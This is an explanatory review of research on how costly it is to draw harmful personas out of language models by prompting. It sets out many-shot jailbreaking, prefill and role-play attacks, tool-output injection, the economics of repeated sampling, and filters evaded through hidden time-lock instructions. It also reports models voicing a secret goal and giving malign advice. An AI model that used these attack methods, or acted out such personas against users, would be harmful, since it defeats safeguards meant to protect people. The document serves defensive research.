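# Has Any Defense Made It Prohibitively Costly to Draw Harmful Characters out of a Language Model by Prompting?

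## What it means to raise the cost of a harmful character

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which their developers have trained to answer as a helpful and harmless assistant. A prompt alone can often lead such a model to speak and act as somebody else, such as a bully, a swindler or a machine with a secret plan. Developers have built many defenses against this, including some that change the model itself and others that monitor its inputs and outputs. A defense can be worth having even if it leaves the harmful character within reach, provided that it makes reaching that character costly enough. Judging this requires care about both how large the cost is and how it is measured.

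### From many voices to one assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. This takes more than grammar. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, for example, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the pretrained model to an author with a very large cast of characters, which researchers often call personas. A character is a stable pattern of speech, values and behavior that a model can take on, though its style may vary with the setting. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends, with the same values throughout.

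Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers format text as a dialogue with marked roles (the operator's standing instructions, the user, the assistant) and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, until the assistant's turns are helpful and harmless. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods as fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of good conduct. Some of this work shapes personality directly. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) calls such "character training" a critical part of companies' post-training that academic research had hardly touched.

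Marks and colleagues hold that post-training refines one character, the Assistant, and makes it the default without removing the others. Measurements inside models fit that view. Lu and colleagues prompted three models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) for every role. They then found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models it ran from fantastical figures to Assistant-like ones, and the default Assistant sat almost at the Assistant-like extreme. They could repeat the analysis on the pretrained version of one of the three, Gemma 2 27B, and found nearly the same directions. They conclude that post-training steers a model toward one region of this space but "only loosely tethers" it there.

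Traits can also spread from other characters to the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models whose Assistant picked up traits after fine-tuning only on third-person stories about humans. Still, the Assistant probably has a special status among the characters. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models, unlike pretrained ones, can recognize when they are generating a text themselves, and argues that the Assistant is distinct in both the model's internal representations and its behavior.

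### Bringing out another character

Drawing out a character through the prompt alone, with the model's weights unchanged, is called in-context elicitation. The simplest method is a role-play instruction, which tells the model whom to be. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) address the model as an expert actor, give it a character profile and a scene, and have it continue in the character's voice. In one scene, Jean Valjean, the reformed convict, paces his office at night because an innocent man is about to be convicted in his place. Some roles barely displace the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues told the model Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked its name, it still introduced itself as Qwen, a language model. It called itself "Alex Carter", a developer with a decade of experience, only after they had also shifted its activations away from the Assistant.

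A language model can infer a pattern from example dialogues and continue it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) illustrate this with translation in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. After a list of English words paired with their French translations, a model will translate the next English word into French. Models pick up a character from examples in the same way. Marks and colleagues recount that in 2021, Askell and colleagues created a rudimentary Assistant by placing fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Each example exchange is called a "shot". A many-shot prompt contains dozens or hundreds of shots in which a supposed assistant misbehaves, and its effect grows with the number of shots according to a power law.

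Prefill is text that someone other than the model puts at the start of the model's reply. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and prefilled its reasoning with an unfinished remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the remark with "making paperclips", a stock goal of AIs in stories about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal. More likely, the model was imitating a familiar fictional AI that suited the opening. For a similar reason, prefill can get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, because helping is the consistent way to continue a reply that begins by agreeing.

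### Harmful characters and dangerous content

The paperclip reply contained nothing that anybody could misuse. An attacker may want the character itself, a hostile, deceitful or lawless figure whose values govern whatever the model does next. Another may want dangerous content, such as weapons instructions, and not care which character provides it. These two goals are easy to confuse because the word "jailbreak", for a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, covers both.

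A model can produce harmful content without taking on a harmful character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained never to refuse a query. It would presumably explain how to make a poison if asked. Yet it scored only 7 percent on 44 questions that might draw out malice, and that score came from a few narrow failings rather than general ill will. Malice appeared when the researchers fine-tuned models on wrong advice. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

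A model can also play a harmful character without producing dangerous content. Yi and colleagues scored how faithfully models played 800 fictional figures, and the average fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters and selfish ones. They argue that safety training makes villains harder to play, and that may well be right. But the scores measure acting, and playing a convincing villain in a labeled scene is different from turning on the user.

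Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to that in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They put eight pieces of reckless advice, on finance or extreme sports, in the prompt and then asked 64 questions, most of them about other things. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave malign replies less than 1 percent of the time when the advice appeared as documents to consult, and 30 to 32 percentage points more often when the same words appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers. It advised a person who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their social support. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no such effect.

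A model's refusal to produce harmful content does not always depend on the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a set of instructions for a biological weapon, with no dialogue around it and so no Assistant turn. The model changed the subject every time. A model could therefore, in principle, fully adopt a villain's voice and still withhold the harmful content that a content test checks for.

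A few studies measure both harmful character and harmful content. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) has separate tests for psychopathic answers and malicious uses, and Ackerman and Panickssery count insults separately from answers to harmful questions. But most cost figures cover only harmful content. The test prompts reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) ask for things like a bomb-making tutorial or a guide to identity theft. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of such requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which prices attacks in dollars, used 360 requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

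Figures like these are limited evidence about how hard it is to draw out a harmful character. A defense could make weapons instructions take a hundred times more effort to extract without making a deceitful character any harder to produce, because a filter for weapons chemistry isn't designed to stop a model from lying about someone's savings. An easy jailbreak also doesn't prove that a harmful character is easy to draw out, as the helpful-only model shows.

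The inference is stronger when the attack itself works through a character. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question with an instruction to be someone likely to answer it. Their models gave harmful answers to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of these, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the questions alone. Here, drawing out the character takes no more effort than getting the harmful content, provided that the character caused the harmful answer. Even then the link between character and harm is loose. Distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with later harmful answers (r between 0.39 and 0.52), and "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, though the demon did more harm.

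Comparing two studies suggests that models susceptible to harmful characters may also be easier to jailbreak. Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Grok model were the clearly susceptible ones in the character test of Liu and colleagues. Timm and colleagues found jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and two later Grok models, but none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Perhaps the same training protects against both problems, or perhaps some companies spend more on every kind of safeguard.

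### What an attacker spends

Elicitation cost is whatever an attacker must use to succeed. For prompts made of examples, the natural unit is the shot, meaning one example, or the token, the fragment of text that models process and providers bill for. A model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, limits how many tokens a prompt can contain. For attackers who work by trial and error, the unit is the query, a single submission to the model. For skilled attackers, it is the hour of expert time.

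Dollars put some of this on one scale. Timm and colleagues price a universal jailbreak, a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain (at least 75 percent, in their test). The estimate is roughly a product:

*price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate*

Suppose each attempt costs five cents and one candidate in a hundred works. An attacker who runs every candidate on 103 requests, the number that Timm and colleagues calculate for a reliable verdict, spends about $515 to find one that works. A thriftier attacker tries each candidate on eight requests first and gives the full test only to the one in twenty that looks promising. That averages under 13 attempts per candidate and costs about $64 against the same defense. The cost therefore depends on both the defense and the method of attack, and a figure from a clumsy attacker can make the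 defense look stronger than it is. This is why it is important to consider an adaptive attacker, who knows or probes the defense and revises the attack accordingly.

Expertise can also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Of 1,000 jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues assembled at random, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 385 of the 500 that one experienced tester put together by hand. Their dollar figures cover only the provider's charges for tokens, not the tester's time or the work of building the tools.

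The last unit is lost capability. A jailbroken model may give worse answers than it would if no jailbreak were needed, a loss known as the jailbreak tax, though Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which the tax disappears as models become more capable. A character can also lose coherence. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations very far from the Assistant, two of their models lapsed into mystical, theatrical prose, which would be little help to someone planning harm. They intervened inside the model, however, and a prompt may never push activations that far.

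### Three readings of "prohibitive"

In its strongest sense, a prohibitive cost is **unbounded**, meaning that no finite budget brings the character out. Testing alone cannot establish this because every test is finite. If 1,000 candidates fail, the true success rate among candidates of that kind could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. Timm and colleagues apply this rule to models they could not break. They report a lower bound on the price and add that the real figure is "potentially an unbounded amount more". The bound holds only for attacks like the ones they tried, which did not include methods that revise a prompt based on the target's replies.

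An attack is **unaffordable** when it could succeed but needs more text than the context window holds, or more money, time or skill than the attacker has. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that about 256 shots would overcome their fine-tuned model's resistance to one set of harmful questions. That is about 32,000 tokens, four times the 8,192-token window they worked with. This protection depends on circumstances outside the defense. A longer window would make the attack feasible, and a government may easily afford an attack that a hobbyist can't.

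A cost is **uncompetitive** when it exceeds the cost of the attacker's next best option, such as a weaker model with weaker safeguards. Timm and colleagues warn that people who are refused by one model can "shop around" for another, and their own work shows how easy that is. They used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download, to draft many of their harmful test requests. They also used downloadable models to rate some of the requests, because proprietary ones frequently refused. A company may be satisfied with imposing an uncompetitive cost even though dangerous content remains easy to get elsewhere.

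For characters, this last reading depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a villain to talk to can find one in a weaker model, but one who wants to corrupt a particular company's assistant, because it reads the company's mail or moves its money, has no substitute. Such an attacker may not need to be the user. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini harmful answers as the output of a software tool, followed by an instruction to continue in the same manner. This raised malign replies by roughly 45 points, about as much as when the answers appeared in the model's own earlier turns. A defense against such an attacker must at least make the attack require more resources than the attacker has, since attacking an easier model instead wouldn't achieve the goal.

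## When the cost could be unbounded in theory

Theory can help to estimate how much harder a defense makes an attack, and whether any defense could make attacks harder without limit. Most of the theoretical work treats a prompt as evidence about which character is speaking. This approach is simple enough to calculate with, and it gives discouraging results for the usual kind of safety training. However, it relies on assumptions that might not hold for a well-trained model.

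### A weighted sum of good and bad behavior

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a probability distribution over text. One can always write such a distribution as a sum of parts, for example one part for each kind of source in the training data. They sort the parts into two groups:

*P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊*

Here P₊ is the well-behaved component, P₋ is the ill-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. To define "ill-behaved", they assume that every sentence has a score on some trait, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A component's behavior is the average score of the sentences it produces.

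Any distribution can be split in two, so the result depends on two further conditions. First, the ill-behaved component must have an average score no higher than some negative number γ after every possible prompt, which means that no prompt makes it behave well on average. Second, the two components must stay distinguishable. Each new sentence sampled from P₋ must on average be more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by more than a fixed amount β on a logarithmic scale, however long the text already is.

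Given these conditions, Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the whole model's average score to within ε of γ, or below it. The prompt needs no more sentences than

*(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)*

with natural logarithms throughout. The bound is finite for every α above zero. Training that makes the bad component rarer, without removing it, therefore lengthens the prompt but never puts the component out of reach.

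### What each example is worth

The proof comes down to Bayes' rule. Take a prompt s. The mixture gives it the probability αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s), and each of the two terms is one component's share. When the model continues the text, each component counts in proportion to its share, so the odds of the bad component against the good one are

*odds after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)*

These are the prior odds times a likelihood ratio. If the prompt consists of n examples, its probability is the product of the probabilities of the examples, each given the ones before it. The likelihood ratio is then a product too, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

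*log odds after n examples = log prior odds + evidence from example 1 + … + evidence from example n*

An example's evidence for the bad component is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the example is under that component than under the good one. It is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds of the bad component by about 2.7.

Suppose the prior odds of a harmful character are one in a million, and each example adds one nat of evidence for it. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the attacker needs about 14 examples to reach even odds. If better training cuts the prior odds to one in a trillion, making the character a million times rarer, the attacker needs about 28, or 14 more. If the prior odds stay at one in a million but each example adds 0.01 nats instead, the attacker needs about 1,400.

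On this model, then, removing the evidence that each example carries is a much stronger defense than shrinking the prior, which helps little. An example in which an assistant insults its user is evidence of a harmful character because a well-behaved assistant would hardly ever do that. It would stop being evidence if the well-behaved component also assigned such text a high probability, for instance because it had learned that users sometimes paste in fake transcripts and that a good assistant simply answers the next question properly.

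The same arithmetic shows how much longer some other defenses make an attack. Wolf and colleagues show that generating n replies to every prompt and delivering only the best-behaved adds (log n)/β sentences to their bound. At one nat per sentence, a company that generated a thousand replies for each one it delivered would make the attacker write about seven more sentences. A fixed opening prompt that tells the model to behave does better, because the extra length grows in proportion to the length of the opening. For one trait in Meta's Llama 2 13B chat, the measured values imply that the attacker must add about one and a half hostile sentences for each sentence in the opening, plus smaller terms. The model's own polite replies during a conversation lengthen the attack in a similar way.

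In real models, later examples seem to count for less than earlier ones. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this on harmful characters. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether various statements were something it would say, after up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a psychopathic, Machiavellian or narcissistic personality. They also tested two gloomier but less dangerous outlooks, such as the belief that life has no meaning. The log odds of an answer in character rose in proportion to N^(1−d), where N is the number of examples and d is a discount between zero and one. The number of examples needed for even odds is then

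*N\* = (L / g)^(1/(1−d))*

where L is the logarithm of the prior odds against the character and g sets how much evidence the examples carry. The full model, with four fitted numbers per character, predicted the behavior on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98.

A discount changes the sums considerably. The table gives the number of examples needed for even odds, first with constant evidence and then with a discount of one half, which makes the total grow with the square root of N. (The one half is for illustration and is not a fitted value.)

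| Total evidence from N examples | Prior odds one in a million | Prior odds one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| N nats | 14 | 28 |
| 0.01 × N nats | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| √N nats | 190 | 760 |
| 0.01 × √N nats | 1.9 million | 7.6 million |

With the discount, the smaller prior quadruples the number of examples needed instead of doubling it, so reducing the prior helps more than the simple version suggests. Weakening the evidence still helps far more. Weakening it a hundredfold now multiplies the number of examples needed by ten thousand, to 1.9 million. At 125 tokens each, they would take about 240 million tokens, too many to fit in the context window.

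Bigelow and colleagues also pushed the model's activations toward or away from each character. A moderate push shifted the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contained, just as a change in the prior would. A defense that pushes activations away from a harmful character by a fixed amount should therefore raise the number of examples needed by a finite amount too.

These experiments can't show that enough examples always succeed, because the researchers chose behaviors they expected the model to pick up almost completely within 128 examples. Agreeing with a psychopathic statement is also very different from acting like a psychopath.

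### What post-training changes

If the prior and the evidence matter so differently, we need to know which one post-training changes. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They derived a curve for how a model's predictions improve with the number of examples. The curve has separate parameters for the prior on each task and for the probability that each task gives to an example, so fitting it before and after post-training shows which parameters changed.

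They began with small models trained from scratch on artificial text from five random generators. They then trained the models further to favor one generator, and used examples in the prompt to bring the other four back. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains on samples of the wanted behavior, modest amounts of training changed the prior sharply and left the models' knowledge of the suppressed generators mostly intact. Larger models needed more training before the prior moved. By contrast, direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected text, altered what the models knew about all five generators, including the favored one.

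Arora and colleagues then compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and three personality tests. Post-training had lowered the prior on the unsafe behaviors, but with enough examples the fitted probability of the unsafe behavior still rose until it leveled off near its maximum. They conclude that post-training changed the prior but not how readily the model learned the behavior from examples, perhaps because post-training uses so little computing power compared with pretraining.

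Post-training may even make each hostile sentence more effective, though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. By their estimate, each hostile sentence carried about five times as much evidence in the post-trained Llama 2 13B as in its pretrained version. This is plausible because the more strictly the good component behaves, the less likely a bad sentence is under it. Suppose that training cuts the prior odds of the bad component from one in a hundred to one in a trillion but raises the evidence from 0.2 nats to 1 nat per example. The attacker would then need 28 examples instead of 23.

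Both studies suggest that ordinary post-training did little to weaken the evidence, but neither is conclusive. The curve that Arora and colleagues derived fits real models about as well as three others that have no Bayesian meaning, with an average error of 0.163 compared with 0.160 to 0.168, so the split between prior and evidence depends partly on the choice of curve. They say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, and companies may now train their flagship models differently. The results on preference optimization at least show that training can change more than the prior.

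### Whether a trained model is a mixture

A trained model need not behave as a fixed mixture. A network computes one function from the text so far to the next token, and training can change that function for any text. A model could start speaking as a villain after ten examples of misbehavior and stop after two hundred, because it had learned to treat a long run of them as a sign of an attack. One could still write this model as a sum of two distributions, but there might be no component that stays bad after every prompt, and the theorem of Wolf and colleagues requires one.

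Whether real models contain such a component is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues could not extract one, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. They then prompted the original model with text generated by the copy. The original's predictions moved toward the copy's, and it began behaving badly after about three sentences, as their fitted values implied. Its replies were either openly bad or tried to avoid being bad, which is roughly what a mixture would produce. These results support the mixture account for one 2023 model and a couple of traits.

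Evidence from newer models is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that eight pieces of reckless advice had no effect on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Those models might contain no such component, but the mixture model predicts much the same result if the component starts with very low odds. If each example adds one nat of evidence, eight examples raise odds of one in a million to only about one in 335, which a 64-question test would usually miss.

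The theorem can also fail if later examples add so little evidence that the total stays bounded. Suppose the first example carries one nat, the next half a nat, the next a quarter, and so on. However many examples the attacker adds, the total never exceeds two nats, and odds of one in a million never get better than about one in 135,000. A defense that achieved this would make the cost of that kind of prompt unbounded. The evidence per example would have to shrink quickly, though. Wolf and colleagues note that their argument still holds when it declines as a power law, and the curves of Bigelow and colleagues decline that way. Within a finite context window, it can also be hard to distinguish a total that levels off from one that keeps rising slowly. An attacker could also look for another kind of text that still carries evidence.

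### Every reply keeps some probability

Even a model that no prompt could shift would not have an unbounded cost in the strictest sense, because of how language models choose words. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)*

A language model computes token probabilities using exponentials, which are always positive, so no token has a probability of exactly zero. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every possible reply has a nonzero probability, including the most harmful ones.

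That chance may be extremely small. If each token in a 100-token reply has a probability of one in ten, the reply turns up once in 10^100 attempts, so in practice it never appears. But prefill shows that a reply that begins by agreeing tends to keep complying. If a model begins by agreeing once in 10,000 attempts and completes half of those replies, it gives the harmful answer once in 20,000 attempts, which a patient attacker could make. Developers can prevent such unlikely replies by discarding the least likely tokens at each step. The attacker then needs a prompt that makes the harmful opening likely enough not to be discarded.

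A positive probability for every sentence does not supply the bad component that the mixture theorem needs. A model with a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a cruel sentence may have no cruel character behind it, and may go straight back to being kind. What the softmax does guarantee is that repeated sampling works eventually, provided that the software discards nothing and nobody stops the attacker. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

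*1 − (1 − p)^k*

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, and 3/p attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. When p is one in 20,000, a 95 percent chance takes 60,000 attempts, which cost $3,000 at five cents each.

An attacker can also use more attempts in place of more examples. In the earlier case, with prior odds of one in a million and one nat per example, seven examples raise the odds to about one in 900. An attacker whose prompt has room for only seven can make up the difference with about 900 attempts. A defense that limits only prompt length therefore lets attackers make up for much of that limit by trying more often.

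The formula implies that the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts grows. Yet when Hughes and colleagues sampled repeatedly against leading models in 2024, the average success rate over many harmful requests improved much more slowly, as a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data for 159 harmful requests and found that each one did follow the exponential rule. But the requests differed enormously in how often a single attempt worked, and a few had tiny success rates. After 50 attempts, the probability that all have failed is only 0.5 percent for a request with a success rate of one in ten, but 99.5 percent for one with a rate of one in 10,000. As the attack goes on, the average depends more and more on the requests with tiny success rates, so it improves slowly.

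They also prove which spread of success rates produces this. If k is the number of attempts, the average follows

*−log(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b)*

exactly when the density of requests near a success rate of zero behaves like p^(b−1), given mild conditions. Suppose b is one half. Cutting the share of requests that still resist from 10 percent to 1 percent then takes a hundred times as many attempts. For a single request with a success rate of one in ten, the same improvement takes only twice as many, from 22 to 44. Llama 3 8B was the exception. Every one of the 159 requests succeeded within the budget, so it had no stubborn cases and its average rose faster than a power law.

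An average attack success rate can therefore leave out most of what a defender wants to know. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer will get one quickly, while one who wants the answer to a particular request that the model rarely answers may need thousands of times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting the distribution of success rates directly, which in their simulations cut the error in predicting the exponent b to about a tenth. But the fit still relies on an assumption about rates too small for the test to measure.

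### Proofs about filters outside the model

The softmax argument doesn't apply to a safeguard outside the model, because the safeguard can withhold a reply altogether. In principle, it could reduce the chance of a harmful answer to zero. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove that for some models, no prompt filter that takes little compute can work.

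Their proof starts from any source of innocent prompts varied enough to produce many different ones. They then construct a source of adversarial prompts and a model to go with it. The adversarial prompts look statistically just like the innocent ones, but each hides an instruction inside a cryptographic time-lock puzzle. The puzzle's maker can produce it quickly, but others can open it only through a long computation whose steps must run in order. The model has time to open the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to open the puzzle and can't even detect it.

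The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved. It also assumes a filter that uses much less compute than the model, and it applies to a model built to look for puzzles. If the model also shares a secret key with attackers or publishes a key for them to use, a weaker cryptographic assumption is enough, and even slow filters fail as long as they can't break the encryption. Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for filters on outputs. For any model, they can construct a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them.

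These results show only that bad cases exist, which is weak evidence about the models people use. An ordinary model would presumably treat one of these adversarial prompts as the innocent text it resembles. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but answer that contrived weaknesses in cryptography tend to become real. They cite the theft of over $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had looked like a theoretical edge case. That is a good reason for caution, but not an estimate of the resources an attack would take. The more useful general lesson is that attackers can hide harmful prompts in anything a model can interpret but its filter can't. The prompt theorem does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model, and none of the results covers detectors that read the model's activations, though classifiers of both kinds are in use.

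Some defenses come with a mathematical guarantee against certain attacks. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, considered attackers who add tokens to a harmful request so that a filter no longer recognizes it. Their method, erase-and-check, deletes the last token and runs the filter on what remains, then deletes the last two, and so on up to a limit d. If the filter flags any version, the method blocks the prompt. If the attacker has added at most d tokens to the end, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so a filter that catches the original will also catch the disguised prompt. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's rate on undisguised requests, which can be measured without trying any attacks. It was 92 percent with Llama 2 as the filter and 100 percent on 120 test requests with a small purpose-trained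 classifier. With up to 20 tokens erased, the method let through about 97 percent of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98 percent with the classifier.

Within the defense's limits, the attacker's cost is unbounded, because no budget helps someone who can only append 20 tokens to a request that the filter detects as harmful. But the limits are tight, and widening them takes much more computation. If an attacker can add one block of up to d tokens anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, the number of checks grows as n × d. If the added tokens can be scattered anywhere, it grows as n^d, and erasing up to six tokens took 28 seconds per prompt even with the small classifier. A many-shot prompt can place 32,000 tokens before the final question, and certifying against a block that size would take about a billion checks.

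The certificate also requires the prompt to contain a harmful request that the filter recognizes once the disguise is removed. Kumar and colleagues don't cover an attacker who rewords the request. The guarantee doesn't help much against an attacker who wants a harmful character, either. If the filter erased the reckless advice from the prompts of Liu and colleagues, it would usually be left with an innocent question, which it should let through.

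Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, certify the output instead, for every possible prompt. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model that they train only on text from the intended domain, such as medical answers. The guide never sees the user's prompt, so no prompt can mislead it directly. The main model proposes a reply, and the system accepts it only if the main model finds it no more than a set number of times as probable as the guide does. The allowance grows with the length of the reply. After T rejected proposals the system abstains. For a reply y of N tokens, this gives

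*probability of y, whatever the prompt ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)*

where G(y) is the guide's probability for y and k sets how strict the test is. A reply that the guide finds wildly improbable stays improbable however clever the prompt.

In the medical test, Emde and colleagues used Llama 3 8B with a guide about a fortieth of its size. They could certify that no off-topic reply in their test set had a probability above one in 100,000, but the system then rejected 15 percent of good medical answers, and its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4 to 66.7 percent. When the limit was one in ten billion, the score fell to 47.7 percent.

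This is the nearest thing to a guarantee that repeated sampling will take many attempts, since a reply whose probability is capped at one in ten billion takes at least ten billion attempts on average to get. But the cap applies to one exact string of words. Someone who wants a threat will accept any wording of it, and if there are a trillion acceptable wordings, their caps add up to more than one and so put no limit on the chance of getting a threat. Emde and colleagues also warn that a small guide often can't distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning, and that their method is better at "shushing" a model than at aligning it. The method works best in a narrow domain. The domain of a general assistant that helps novelists includes villains' speeches, so a guide trained on it would let them through.

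## Fine-tuning against many-shot prompts

A long run of examples in a prompt can bring out a harmful character, so a natural defense is to train the model on many such prompts to keep its usual character when it replies. Two studies tried this, with different results. In the first, the trained model needed more examples before it gave harmful replies, but the trend implied that a long enough prompt would still produce them. In the second, adding examples mostly stopped helping the attacker, but the researchers did not test prompts longer than those used in training.

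### How misbehavior grows with the number of examples

The first study is *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by Anil and colleagues at Anthropic and several other institutions. They tested many-shot prompts with up to a few hundred examples on five models from 2023: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. The tests required access to programming interfaces, because the ChatGPT and Claude websites did not let users insert invented turns into a conversation.

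Two of their three test sets measure character. One has yes-or-no questions that reveal traits such as psychopathy, narcissism or a belief that the ends justify the means. The other has 568 harmless questions, such as whether the assistant knows anything about Cantonese opera, and the score is how often the reply insults the user. The third set contains requests for harmful content, such as help with a disinformation campaign.

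About 128 examples were enough to make all five models give psychopathic answers almost every time. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after only about 8 examples. Harmful content took far more. With 8 examples, Claude 2.0 helped with about 1 percent of the requests involving deception, and it needed 128 to reach 51 percent. Anyone who had measured only those requests would have overestimated the number of examples needed for an insulting character by a factor of about 16. (The comparison is rough, since each test used examples of its own kind of misbehavior.)

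Counting harmful replies doesn't work well when they are rare, so the researchers also measured the loss. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives one particular harmful reply. A probability of 1 percent is a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 37 percent is a loss of 1. In all three test sets, the average loss fell as a power law in the number of examples, n:

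*loss = C × n^(−α) + K*

Here C sets how high the loss starts, α sets how fast it falls, and K is a floor that it approaches but never passes. If K is zero, the number of examples that brings the loss down to some level L follows in two steps. Setting C × n^(−α) equal to L gives n^α = C/L, and so

*n = (C/L)^(1/α)*

With C = 8, L = 1 and α = 0.5, the attacker needs 64 examples. Doubling C raises that to 256. Halving α instead raises it to 4,096.

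On a graph with logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line with intercept log C and slope −α. A defense that raises the intercept multiplies the number of examples an attack needs by a finite factor. A defense that flattens the slope lowers α, and if the slope reaches zero, no number of examples is enough. The intercept corresponds roughly to the prior in the mixture model, and the slope to the evidence.

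Raising the floor, K, would also work. The attacker needs (C/(L − K))^(1/α) examples, and once K reaches L, no number of examples is enough. Anil and colleagues analyzed a simplified model in which one attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier text, averages over all the examples. As examples accumulate, the average settles and the attack's success rate levels off, possibly below 100 percent. A high floor is therefore conceivable, but training did not noticeably change K in their experiments.

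The loss is an imperfect measure of safety because it reflects the probability of only one exact wording, and a model can insult nearly everybody while giving each particular insult a low probability. Researchers therefore have to sample replies to find out what level of loss is dangerous, and that level can differ between test sets.

Two further findings made the problem look hard. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes on many tasks, so they needed fewer examples. The same kind of power law also described how models learn harmless tasks, such as answering trivia and logic questions, from examples. If one mechanism underlies both, a defense that stops a model from learning misbehavior in context might also stop it from learning anything else that way.

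### Training that moved only the intercept

Anil and colleagues first examined how ordinary post-training affected the power law. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept, but neither reduced the slope.

They then trained directly against the attack. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote prompts with 1 to 10 examples, in which the questions and answers could each be harmless or harmful, and trained the model to always finish with a harmless reply. They tested it on prompts with up to 30 examples. The intercept rose again, while the slope barely changed. For reinforcement learning, they used a smaller Claude model and replaced the prompts that normally teach harmlessness with many-shot prompts of up to 10 examples. A second model scored the replies and penalized harmful ones. The pattern was the same, even when many-shot prompts made up as much as half of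 the training mix.

Raising the intercept can still help considerably. In the example above, quadrupling C raises the number of examples the attacker needs from 64 to 1,024. At 125 tokens each, those would exactly fill a context window of 128,000 tokens. The researchers acknowledge that raising the intercept might be enough for models with a limited window. But developers keep lengthening the windows, and attackers can lower the intercept again. When the researchers combined many-shot prompts with another jailbreak that needed no access to the model's internals, harmful replies became more likely at every prompt length. If such a combination halves C, the attacker in the example needs only a quarter as many examples.

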